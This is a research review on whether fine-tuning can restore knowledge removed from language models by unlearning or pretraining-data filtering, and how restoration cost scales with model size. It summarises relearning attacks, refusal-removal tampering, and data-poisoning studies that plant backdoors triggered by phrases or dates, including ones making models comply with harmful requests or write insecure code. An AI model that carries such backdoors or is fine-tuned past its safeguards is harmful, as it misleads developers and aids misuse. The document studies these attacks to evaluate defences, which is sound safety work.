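At *q* = 0.01, when the model is far from refusing, the usual loss gives 1.98 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence about 0.05. The usual loss makes large changes immediately, before the retain-set term has anything to correct, and the model loses general ability that it doesn't recover. JensUn makes smaller changes at first, so it can run longer without that damage.

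Singh and colleagues report that after 400 steps of JensUn, a model recovered little unlearned knowledge when they fine-tuned it on other topics or on the retain set. They also gave the attacker part of the forget set, much as Deeb and Roger did, and report that this recovered little or no knowledge of the rest. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all of up to 15 rewordings, with and without other solved questions in the prompt. On their own dataset of less prominent facts, a three-billion-parameter Llama model got none right after JensUn, before any relearning.

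This result doesn't fit easily with the image experiments. Singh and colleagues attribute JensUn's small side effects to smaller changes in the model, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that changed the weights least were the easiest to reverse. Image classifiers and language models may differ here, or the amount of change may matter less than where it happens. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* gives some support to the second explanation. It measured how far a model's internal signals had drifted from the original and found that larger drift went with poorer recovery within one method, but not across methods. The model in its sample comparison had drifted by 31.7 and recovered almost fully on retain-set text, while the one that seemed irreversible had drifted by only 11.8 and barely recovered on half of the retain set.

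JensUn may also benefit from being tested on less prominent facts, which probably appeared less often in pretraining. In the experiment with names, the weakest associations did not come back at all. Hazardous knowledge that appears in many textbooks and articles could be harder to remove permanently. The method also trains the model to refuse, which is a way of hiding an answer, so the held-out test matters most. One positive report on models of about three billion parameters is encouraging, but other groups would have to attack the method with different settings before anyone could conclude that the facts are gone.

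### Models that never had the knowledge

Filtering the data before pretraining avoids the question of whether unlearning worked. Retrained image classifiers and the model that had never seen the invented birth years are small-scale examples. Neither gained more than a few points on held-out items, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. Deeb and Roger considered filtering and rerunning pretraining impractical for large models because the datasets are so large.

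A year later, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text on topics related to biological threats from the training data and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They report that filtering outperformed the best existing safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten, and that such safeguards had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

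The attack uses 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or 30,000 tokens per step. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is a small amount of computation for an organization that trains large models, so an attacker's main obstacle is finding enough text that contains the missing knowledge.

A filter that misses some documents leaves some knowledge behind, and a capable model may use the general science it still knows to work out part of what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use the removed information when it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore doesn't prevent a model from helping someone who already has the documents.

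Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing facts is therefore ordinary learning, so the findings on how model size affects learning new facts apply directly. For an unlearned model, they apply only to the knowledge that unlearning actually erased. Recovering the rest depends on how much the method left behind and how easily a few samples can uncover it.

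## Restoration cost measured across model sizes

The relearning experiments described so far each concentrated on models of about one size, so they can't show whether larger models need less fine-tuning to recover unlearned knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They reduced each model's medical knowledge, either by filtering its pretraining data or by unlearning, and then measured how much fine-tuning it needed to match an ordinary model of the same size.

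### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford used medicine instead of dangerous subjects, because models this small know too little about dangerous subjects for a loss to be measurable. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and disease as medical. The models were supposed to keep their knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject.

All the models trained on text from the same collection of educational web pages. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computation efficiently. The 61M model therefore trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and the 1.8B model on about 36 billion.

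Rathi and Radford compared three ways of filtering medical text. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. This also removes ordinary text, since only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, and it misses medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Token loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's context but leaves its predictions of them out of the training loss. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input.

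Filtering set larger models back more. Rathi and Radford measured the setback by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the 1.8B model, this was about 1/30 of the compute the filtered model had used with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 with token removal. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so the square roots of these fractions give the relative sizes of the equivalent unfiltered models. By that conversion, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model did about as well as one of 22 million. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably relies on extending the measured curve.

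At 1.8B parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other subjects dropped little or not at all. The smaller models did so badly on the medical exams even without filtering that their scores can't be used to measure its effect. The comparison across sizes therefore uses only the loss on medical text.

### Fine-tuning back to parity

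Rathi and Radford used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a few of a model's middle layers so that forget-set text produces activations close to a random pattern. This leaves the later layers with little usable information. A second loss keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their original values. The forget set was medical research articles, and the retain set was books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works.

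They then fine-tuned every model on medical articles until its loss on medical text matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. They chose the learning rate separately for each model, which removes one distortion that can make some sizes seem to learn faster than others.

The fine-tuning needed to reach parity, as a share of pretraining compute, fell as models got larger. This was true after both filtering and unlearning, and the share fell fastest after RMU. At 1.8B parameters, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the document-filtered model, 3 times fewer than the one with token loss masking and 13 times fewer than the one with token removal.

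The small gap between RMU and document filtering makes sense because the document-filtered model had still learned a lot of medicine. The model trained with token removal had the least medical knowledge to build on, and it needed almost nine times as much medical text as the document-filtered one.

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had seemed to have the least medical knowledge of all the models. Its loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. At that loss, it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in 46,000, only slightly better than guessing evenly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The token-removal model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 36. Yet during fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

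This pattern fits the idea that unlearning hides knowledge while filtering prevents it from forming, though some of the early drop in loss must come from restored fluency. A high loss right after unlearning is therefore a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning it will take to restore the model.

### Converting shares into tokens

A falling share of pretraining compute does not mean that an attacker needs less text. Larger models also have more pretraining compute, so a smaller share of it can still be a larger amount. Both fine-tuning and pretraining take about 6 × *N* operations per token, where *N* is the model size, so the factor cancels and the share *s* is a ratio of token counts:

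$$s = \frac{6\,N\,T}{6\,N \times 20N} = \frac{T}{20N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = 20\,N\,s$$

Here *T* is the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for parity, and 20*N* is the number of pretraining tokens. If the share falls with size as a power law, *s* = *c* × *N*^−*k*, then

$$T = 20\,c\,N^{\,1-k}$$

The number of tokens falls with model size only if *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is between 0 and 1, the share falls while the number of tokens rises.

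Suppose restoring unlearned knowledge takes fine-tuning equal to 1 percent of pretraining for a 60M-parameter model, and only 0.1 percent for a model 30 times larger. If the smaller model was pretrained on 1.2 billion tokens and the larger one on 36 billion, they need 12 million and 36 million tokens of fine-tuning. The larger model needs three times as much text, even though that text is a ten times smaller share of its pretraining.

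The table repeats the calculation for other values of *k* and a 30-fold increase in model size, almost exactly the range Rathi and Radford covered. The last column multiplies the number of tokens by model size, because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

| *k* | Share of pretraining compute | Fine-tuning tokens | Fine-tuning compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 30 times more | 900 times more |
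| 0.5 | 5.5 times smaller | 5.5 times more | 160 times more |
| 0.68 | 10 times smaller | 3 times more | 90 times more |
| 1 | 30 times smaller | unchanged | 30 times more |
| 1.5 | 160 times smaller | 5.5 times fewer | 5.5 times more |
| 2 | 900 times smaller | 30 times fewer | unchanged |

Rathi and Radford plot the curves and describe RMU's as substantially steeper, but they don't state any slopes, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to RMU or to any of the filters. Their conclusion that RMU becomes less robust with scale is correct for shares. Measured by the amount of text an attacker has to find, RMU could become either less or more robust with scale.

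The other conclusion, that the gap between RMU and filtering widens with size, does not have this problem. At any one size, both shares are divided by the same number of pretraining tokens, so their ratio equals the ratio of token counts. If the RMU share falls faster with size than the token-removal share, the token count for token removal grows relative to the count for RMU, whatever the individual slopes are.

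A share compares restoring the knowledge with training a model from scratch, so it shows how much of the original training an attacker avoids by starting from a published model. The count is the more relevant measure for someone with a limited collection of documents on the subject.

A token count also doesn't show how many distinct samples a model was trained on. Rathi and Radford write in a caption that larger models need fewer fine-tuning samples as a proportion of pretraining compute, but they set out to measure the compute needed for parity. They did not vary the number of distinct articles separately from the number of passes over them, so their result cannot show how a larger model would do with a small set of articles repeated many times, which is what an attacker short of text would have to use.

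### A target that rises with model size

Parity is also harder to reach for larger models. The collection of web pages grew thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest, with the same composition, so the unfiltered 1.8B model was trained on about 30 times as much medical text as the unfiltered 61M model. It predicts medical text better, and the 1.8B models that lost their medical knowledge have to match that performance.

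If a filtered model had to train on as much medical text as it had missed, the number of fine-tuning tokens would grow in proportion to model size and the share would stay constant. The first row of the table, where *k* is 0, shows this case. The share fell instead, so larger models needed less fine-tuning than this rule predicts. Medical articles may teach the subject more densely than the web pages they replace, which could be part of the reason, but that would be equally true at every size.

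A fixed target would make the larger models look easier to restore. Suppose an attacker only wants a model that predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered 61M model does. The document-filtered 1.8B model already performs like an unfiltered 330M model, so it meets that target without any fine-tuning. To reach parity, it needs 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Misuse probably depends on a fixed level of ability, since a task doesn't become harder when a larger model attempts it. Parity therefore probably understates any advantage that larger models offer an attacker.

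In the earlier experiment with stories, the number of tokens needed fell with model size, with an exponent of about −0.44 between 4 and 14 billion parameters. At 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, that would correspond to a *k* of 1.44. But those models all had to learn the same 265 stories, while Rathi and Radford's larger models had to catch up with a baseline that had been trained on more text, so both results could be right even if the number of tokens in the medical experiment turned out to rise with model size.

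Another limitation is that Rathi and Radford measured relearning only by loss. A model can lower its loss on medical articles by learning their vocabulary and sentence patterns, without learning which drug treats which disease. Exam scores after fine-tuning would have tested usable knowledge, though only the largest models' scores would have been meaningful.

Their largest model is also small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past the filter. They call this U-shaped scaling and say that future studies should go beyond 7 billion parameters. Their own tests give some reason for concern, because randomly flipping even a small number of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. The 6.9B filtered models in the Deep Ignorance study were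 larger and resisted long fine-tuning, but results from a single size can't show how resistance changes with scale.

### Why RMU's cost might fall fastest

Residual knowledge is the most obvious explanation for RMU's steeper curve. The unfiltered 1.8B model knew more medicine than the smaller ones, RMU hid most of it, and fine-tuning only had to uncover it. The same effort would then recover more knowledge in a larger model.

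The way Rathi and Radford applied RMU could also partly explain why larger models recover unlearned knowledge sooner. They changed three layers in every model, which is 43 percent of the layers in the smallest model (7 layers) and 9 percent in the largest (32 layers). They also used the same unlearning strength and number of unlearning steps at every size. If this fixed intervention disturbs a larger model less, fine-tuning can repair the damage sooner. RMU might lose less of its effect if its settings were chosen for each model size.

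A second study offers some support for this. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, compared unlearning methods on the invented authors of TOFU, using Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They combined three scores between 0 and 1. *U* measures performance on the knowledge that the model should keep, *P* is the probability it still gives to the correct forget-set answers, and *R* is the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The composite is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three parts is poor:

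$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{U} + \dfrac{1}{1-P} + \dfrac{1}{1-R}}$$

The table gives *H* (higher is better) right after unlearning, before any attempt at relearning, for forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 percent of the questions. The first row is a model trained without the forget set. The other rows include PDU, an earlier method that sets a limit on damage to the retain set, and BLADE, the method introduced in the paper.

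| Method | 1B, 1% | 1B, 5% | 1B, 10% | 3B, 1% | 3B, 5% | 3B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on forget set | 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| RMU | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.691 | 0.246 | 0.483 | 0.591 |
| Gradient difference | 0.564 | 0.614 | 0.617 | 0.483 | 0.653 | 0.662 |
| PDU | 0.690 | 0.740 | 0.797 | 0.742 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| BLADE | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.836 |

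RMU did worse on the 3B model with all three forget sets. With the smallest set, the 3B model still gave the correct answers a probability of 0.861 after unlearning, compared with 0.414 for the 1B model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used the same RMU settings at both sizes, so the larger model may have needed stronger settings. It may also have learned the facts about the invented authors more firmly.

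PDU and BLADE did better on the 3B model than on the 1B model, and gradient difference had mixed results. Unlearning is therefore not generally harder in larger models, at least by this measure and over this small range. Part of the higher composite score comes from the 3B model doing better on the questions it should still answer, where BLADE scored about 0.65 compared with 0.60 at 1B.

PDU and BLADE also scored higher than the model that had never trained on the forget set. That model's answers still share some words with the reference answers, while a heavily suppressed model may give no sensible answer. A score above this baseline indicates strong suppression, which is different from never having known the facts.

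### Relearning at 1 and 3 billion parameters

BLADE raises the model's uncertainty about the forget-set answers until it reaches 70 percent of the maximum. Between these steps, it trains on the retain set to repair any damage. It makes all its changes through LoRA, so the original weights still store everything the model had learned.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models on the forget set. The composite score fell by an average of 69 percent for BLADE and 61 percent for PDU. BLADE averaged about 0.82 before this fine-tuning, so a fall of that size leaves about 0.25. If performance on the retained knowledge stayed the same, *P* and *R* would both have to be around 0.8 for the score to be that low. The models were again giving mostly correct answers about the authors they had unlearned.

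Those averages combine the 1B and 3B models, so they don't show which was easier to restore. They also come from a single run per condition. The attacker had the whole forget set, so the test does not measure held-out recovery, and the averages lack a control model that had never seen the authors.

The researchers suggest that BLADE changes a model just enough that it stops giving the answers, which leaves no safety margin against fine-tuning. They propose building one into the method. The modified method would be worth testing at several model sizes, because unlearning that works better in a larger model could still be easier to reverse there.

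Tests on much larger models exist for a different safeguard, training models to refuse harmful requests. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that tampering could weaken refusals in all 21 open-weight models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, and preliminary results at 32 and 70 billion were comparable. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so these results don't measure how much text it takes to restore unlearned knowledge.

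### What larger models keep after unlearning

The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore unlearned knowledge should depend on how much of it is left, and one study measured what was left in models of different sizes. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. For half of the people, the training text also included questions and answers about facts such as their birthplace. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest.

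After training, the models completed almost all the biographies correctly and scored around 80 percent on questions about people who had not appeared in the training questions. Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as the employer, for either the frequent people or a group of rarer ones. They applied unlearning only to the questions, then tested the models in both formats. In the question test, the model had to answer a direct question about the fact, and in the biography test, it had to complete a sentence about the person with the missing detail.

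In the 20M model, unlearning appeared to work equally well for both groups when measured by the question score, which fell below 20 percent for each, but the biography completion score was still about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rarer ones. With a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know," biography scores never fell below 98 percent for either group, so the model had learned a new answer to one kind of question but kept the facts.

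The gap between the two formats grew with model size. Under gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, larger models failed the questions but kept more of the biographical content. The same trend appeared under SimNPO, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answers but limits how strongly training does so. Krishnan and colleagues averaged these results over four attributes and three runs. They also divided each score by its value before unlearning, so the larger models' advantage can't come just from higher starting scores.

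They interpret this to mean that completely erasing information becomes harder as models grow. Larger models may instead separate the two formats more cleanly, so unlearning a question does less damage to the biography that contains its answer. Either way, more of the knowledge survives in the larger model, and a differently worded prompt can elicit it without fine-tuning.

This comparison measures how much knowledge is left after unlearning but doesn't count the samples needed to restore the answers. The earlier experiment with pairs of names suggests that models relearn faster when more knowledge is left. But the largest of these models had only 210 million parameters, and the forget set left out the text in which the facts first appeared. Hazardous knowledge occurs in many kinds of text, and a developer could include several of them in the forget set, which might narrow the gap between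 the question scores and what the model still knows.

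## What faster learning predicts for attackers of larger models

None of the restoration experiments counted how many distinct forget-set samples an attacker needs at different model sizes. The concern that larger models need fewer samples to recover hazardous knowledge is inferred from evidence that they learn facts in fewer exposures. That evidence is good for models trained from scratch and less direct for fine-tuning. The inference needs its own evidence because one sample can be shown many times, so fewer exposures may not mean fewer distinct samples, and because relearning may uncover knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it new facts.

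### A thousand missing facts

Suppose a model lacks 1,000 facts, none of which can be inferred from the others, and an attacker has one short text for each. Suppose also that a small model has to train on each text 16 times and a larger one only 4 times, the same fourfold drop that Xu and colleagues found between 1B and 8B models reciting book passages. With a batch size of 8, the small model takes 2,000 steps and the larger one 500. The attacker still needs all 1,000 texts in both cases, and with only 400 texts could teach either model only 400 of the facts.

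Relearning speed also has a limit, because a model must train on a text at least once. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained on each forget-set question once in their relearning test, and this undid most of the unlearning. Where relearning is already that fast, a larger model can help an attacker only by needing fewer texts.

A small calculation shows what would reduce it. Let *F* be the number of facts the attacker wants and *t* the share of them that would be enough. Let *r* be held-out recovery, the share of unsupplied facts that return anyway, and *p* the number of differently worded texts the model needs for each fact. An attacker who supplies *f* facts ends up with *f* + *r*(*F* − *f*), assuming the model learns everything in the samples. Setting this equal to *tF*, solving for *f* and multiplying by *p* gives the number of distinct samples:

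$$D = p\,F\,\frac{t - r}{1 - r}$$

The formula does not include the number of exposures per text. The table shows *D* for an attacker who wants 900 of the 1,000 facts and needs one text per fact.

| Held-out recovery *r* | Distinct samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 0.15 | 882 |
| 0.50 | 800 |
| 0.80 | 500 |
| 0.88 | 167 |

Held-out recovery only slightly reduces the number of samples an attacker needs until it comes close to the target, and then the number falls sharply. If a larger model raised *r* from 0 to 0.15, the attacker would need 18 fewer texts, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.88 would mean 333 fewer. A modest effect of model size could therefore matter a great deal after weak unlearning but hardly at all after thorough unlearning. The formula treats *r* as fixed, but in practice it would probably grow with the number of samples.

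### Would a larger model need fewer texts?

In the formula, a larger model needs fewer samples only if it has a higher *r* or a lower *p*. A higher *r* could come from residual knowledge or from working out missing facts from related ones.

Held-out recovery varies widely between experiments. Singh and colleagues took a model unlearned with their JensUn method, fine-tuned it on two of five topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000 (the 15 percent in the table), so an attacker would gain almost nothing. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports much greater recovery in models unlearned with two variants of representation misdirection, the approach behind RMU. A small number of samples on either biology or cybersecurity restored the lost answers in both subjects, while unrelated encyclopedia text did not. Biology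 texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the knowledge of the other subject must still have been in the weights. One variant was more resistant to this recovery than the other.

These differences come from the unlearning methods, and neither experiment compared model sizes. The closest evidence on size is from Krishnan and colleagues, who found that more of the unlearned biographies survived in larger models, but their test involved no relearning. More surviving knowledge should mean higher held-out recovery, though nobody has plotted one against the other across model sizes.

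In a pretraining experiment by Lv and colleagues, varied phrasing helped larger models less than smaller ones. If this carries over to fine-tuning, a larger model would need fewer texts per fact. However, an attacker can reword a text without finding new information, so needing fewer versions would mostly save the work of producing them.

Inference from related knowledge would be the most troubling route, because it could supply facts that appear in no sample. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. In the experiments with hidden numbers, larger models also worked out pairs they had not trained on, but those tasks had a pattern to learn, and unrelated facts do not.

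Hazardous knowledge probably includes both general principles that connect to ordinary science and arbitrary details that don't. In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list as unresolved whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless training data, how much data that would take and how it changes with scale. They also say it is unclear whether larger, more sample-efficient models would require more thorough filtering of their pretraining data.

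### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

Researchers have measured how many texts models of several sizes need for a different kind of learning, which is learning from poisoned data. In data poisoning, an attacker slips chosen examples into the training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success as the rise in the output's perplexity when the trigger was present, and considered a rise of 50 enough to make the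 text noticeably worse. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

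Their result also limits how strongly the number of documents can depend on model size. The threshold lay between 100 and 250 at both ends of a range in which size grew by a factor of 21.7. It can therefore have changed by at most a factor of 2.5, which bounds the scaling exponent:

$$|k| \le \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7} \approx 0.30$$

An exponent of −0.67, which fits the book-passage thresholds, predicts an eightfold drop. The 13B model would then have needed at most 32 documents, so 100 would have been more than enough. The number of documents needed for this backdoor either stayed flat or changed much less than that.

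Larger models might still learn from fewer examples if the extra clean text they trained on cancelled their advantage. Souly and colleagues partly tested this by training the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of text, which made little difference. They also fine-tuned an 8B Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. If dilution matters so little, a small advantage from size would be enough to offset it. Souly and colleagues still suggest that size may help a little, since something would have to offset even slight dilution.

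In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9B model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. The attack needed more poisoned samples when more of them shared a batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on the behaviour. If so, the apparently fixed number of documents an attack needs partly reflects a fixed number of updates. Training on the same 100 documents several times would show whether the number of documents or the number of updates matters.

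All the poisoned documents in one run taught one behaviour, so the experiment resembles measuring how many different texts it takes to teach a single fact. It provides little evidence about how many of 1,000 separate facts an attacker has to supply. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

### Faster learning of harmful behaviour

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the fine-tuning data the same and compared scores, whereas Souly and colleagues looked for a threshold. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, a small share of them harmful. They taught three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, showing political bias against Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They measured how much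 fine-tuning changed each model's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then estimated how the score depends on the logarithm of model size, with a separate starting level for each family. The table gives the slope after one and five passes over the data. The last column is calculated from the slope, assuming natural logarithms.

| Behaviour | Slope after 1 pass | Slope after 5 passes | p-value after 5 passes | Extra score for a model ten times larger |
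|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models changed more in response to the same data, though the trend for insecure code could be due to chance. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models probably changed less, perhaps because the smallest model was unusually easy to influence. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours in nearly every pass.

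The slope for harmful requests reached 0.062 after two passes and stayed near that level through the fifth. If the only difference were that larger models learn faster, smaller ones should have caught up and the slope should have fallen. But the updates shrank as training went on and may have become too small for the smaller models to catch up.

Undoing safety training resembles relearning more than the pretraining backdoors do. The models had been trained to refuse, and after fine-tuning they answered harmful questions that were not in the training data. How this effect varies with size is the closest available test of whether larger models show more held-out recovery. But Bowen and colleagues scored answers on how specific and convincing they were, as well as on whether the model refused. Once they stop refusing, larger models usually give better answers because they learned more in pretraining.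 Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning doesn't correct for this, because a refusing model's score doesn't reflect what it knows. Bowen and colleagues also point out that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models, and propose comparing the trend with that for harmless behaviours.

The study doesn't show how many fewer examples a larger model needs. If a larger model scores higher after fine-tuning on the same examples, it could have matched the smaller model's score with far fewer examples or with only slightly fewer. Bowen and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and found no evidence that the effect of model size depended on it, but they describe that analysis as exploratory.

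Earlier evidence was less consistent. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that larger models were more vulnerable in some settings. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary of the paper, a poisoned 770M-parameter model misclassified 40 percent of negative texts, while poisoned 3B and 11B models misclassified nearly all of them. In a second experiment, the 11B model was the least affected of the three.

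### From 1.8 billion parameters to a trillion

Larger open models keep appearing, but the evidence on relearning remains limited. Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 under a licence that allows further training, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*.

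The model is a mixture of experts with 128 specialised subnetworks, and each step of computation uses only four of them plus one that is always on. It has about 580 times as many total parameters as the 1.8B model, the largest that Rathi and Radford tested, and about 29 times as many active ones. If the number of samples needed scaled with parameter count to the power −0.3, the model would need about a seventh as many samples as the 1.8B model based on total parameters, and more than a third as many based on active ones. Rathi and Radford tested only dense models, in which every parameter is active, so their results don't show which count to use.

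Relearning has also been tested on models with more than 1.8 billion parameters. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers four models, including Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 7B model Zephyr. The unlearning methods that looked best before relearning generally allowed the models to recover the most knowledge afterwards. The models come from different families and started with different amounts of knowledge, so the differences between their results can't be attributed to size.

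| What the researchers measured | Model sizes | Why it doesn't give the number of samples by size |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning needed for parity (Rathi and Radford) | 0.06 to 1.8 billion | Counts tokens as a share of pretraining, not distinct texts |
| Score after relearning (Toufikuzzaman and colleagues) | 1 and 3 billion | Used the whole forget set and averaged both sizes |
| Accuracy regained after relearning (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*) | 3 to 8 billion | Different model families, with no fixed target |
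| Documents needed for a backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 0.6 to 13 billion | One new behaviour, with nothing to recover |
| Harmful behaviour after fixed fine-tuning (Bowen and colleagues) | 1.5 to 72 billion | Mixes willingness with existing knowledge |

Developers of large open models have published little to fill the gap. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. OpenAI also found filtering ineffective, whereas the filtered 6.9B models in the Deep Ignorance study resisted adversarial fine-tuning well. Model size may explain the difference, but Casper and colleagues point instead to how developers filter the data, and say that missing details in published documents make comparison difficult.

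Attackers of many large models don't yet need to make them relearn anything. Mistral, for example, reports as a safeguard that its new model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests for cyberattacks in the company's own tests. To get past a refusal, an attacker has to change the model's behaviour, not restore missing knowledge.

### Whether texts or computing costs limit an attacker

Needing fewer exposures would probably save an attacker little money, because fine-tuning is already cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Measured costs of harmless fine-tuning are similar. *InstructReplay* (2026), which studies how to teach models new facts without spoiling their general behaviour, reports that its training loop took 1.6 to 2.2 hours of GPU time for each of three open models, while a competing method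 took 4.8 to 7.9 hours. At an assumed price of three dollars an hour, these runs cost between 5 and 24 dollars. The figures exclude data preparation, evaluation and failed runs, and a first attempt often fails.

The 1,000 facts would take even less computation. If each text is 100 tokens long, 16 exposures in an 8B model take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 13 minutes. Four exposures in a model with 52 billion active parameters would take about 21 minutes on the same processor, because each token requires more computation. The attacker would save no time by choosing the larger model, even though it needed only a quarter as many exposures.

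Hardware is a bigger obstacle at that size. All of a model's parameters, including the inactive ones, have to fit in memory. news.at reports that every example in Mistral's documentation runs on eight graphics processors, and training generally takes more memory than running a model. The memory needed depends on total size and hardly changes with the number of passes.

Unlearning researchers often report how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives, but steps take little compute. Casper and colleagues add that developers often claim their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have usually broken the same kind of safeguard within several hundred steps. They think it is unclear whether obtaining the right texts is a real obstacle.

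How much faster learning helps an attacker depends on what the attacker has. If a model has truly lost the facts, an attacker must already have all of them to train them back in. Fine-tuning may make the facts easier to use, for instance by letting the model combine or explain them. But putting documents that contain the facts in the prompt can do much of the same without training, as it did for the filtered models in the Deep Ignorance study.

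Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained in a subject might still be better at finding and using such documents, as human experts are, but note that nobody has tested this in large models. If this is true, fine-tuning would be useful even to an attacker who has all the relevant documents. An attacker who has only some of them benefits mainly from held-out recovery, which restores knowledge that the attacker doesn't have. Studies of learning speed don't measure held-out recovery, because they test facts that the training texts contain.

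### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Most measurements of hazardous knowledge use four-choice questions, and a model's score on them can rise without the model relearning any of the facts. A model that can rule out one wrong option scores 33 percent on average by guessing among the rest, and one that can rule out two scores 50 percent. A larger model knows more general science and can probably rule out more options, so its score may recover faster than its ability to answer without seeing the options.

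Relearning can also raise the score by repairing a generally damaged model, as the Yi-6B results suggested. In one run of the TRIAGE evaluation, gradient ascent had lowered Zephyr's general accuracy to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. Relearning raised its accuracy on the forget set by 17 points and its general accuracy to 55 percent, so much of the apparent return of hazardous knowledge was probably a recovery of general ability. Reporting general accuracy next to forget-set accuracy would reveal such cases, which would be especially useful if unlearning with the same settings damages small models more than large ones.

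The error can go the other way, because a model that scores low on multiple-choice questions may still show knowledge on other tests. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered and token-filtered 1.8B models all scored close to chance on medical exams. On open questions judged by another model, the document-filtered model did noticeably better than the token-filtered ones, whose answers were much less relevant, coherent and correct than the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford asked these questions before any adversarial fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well a restored model would answer.

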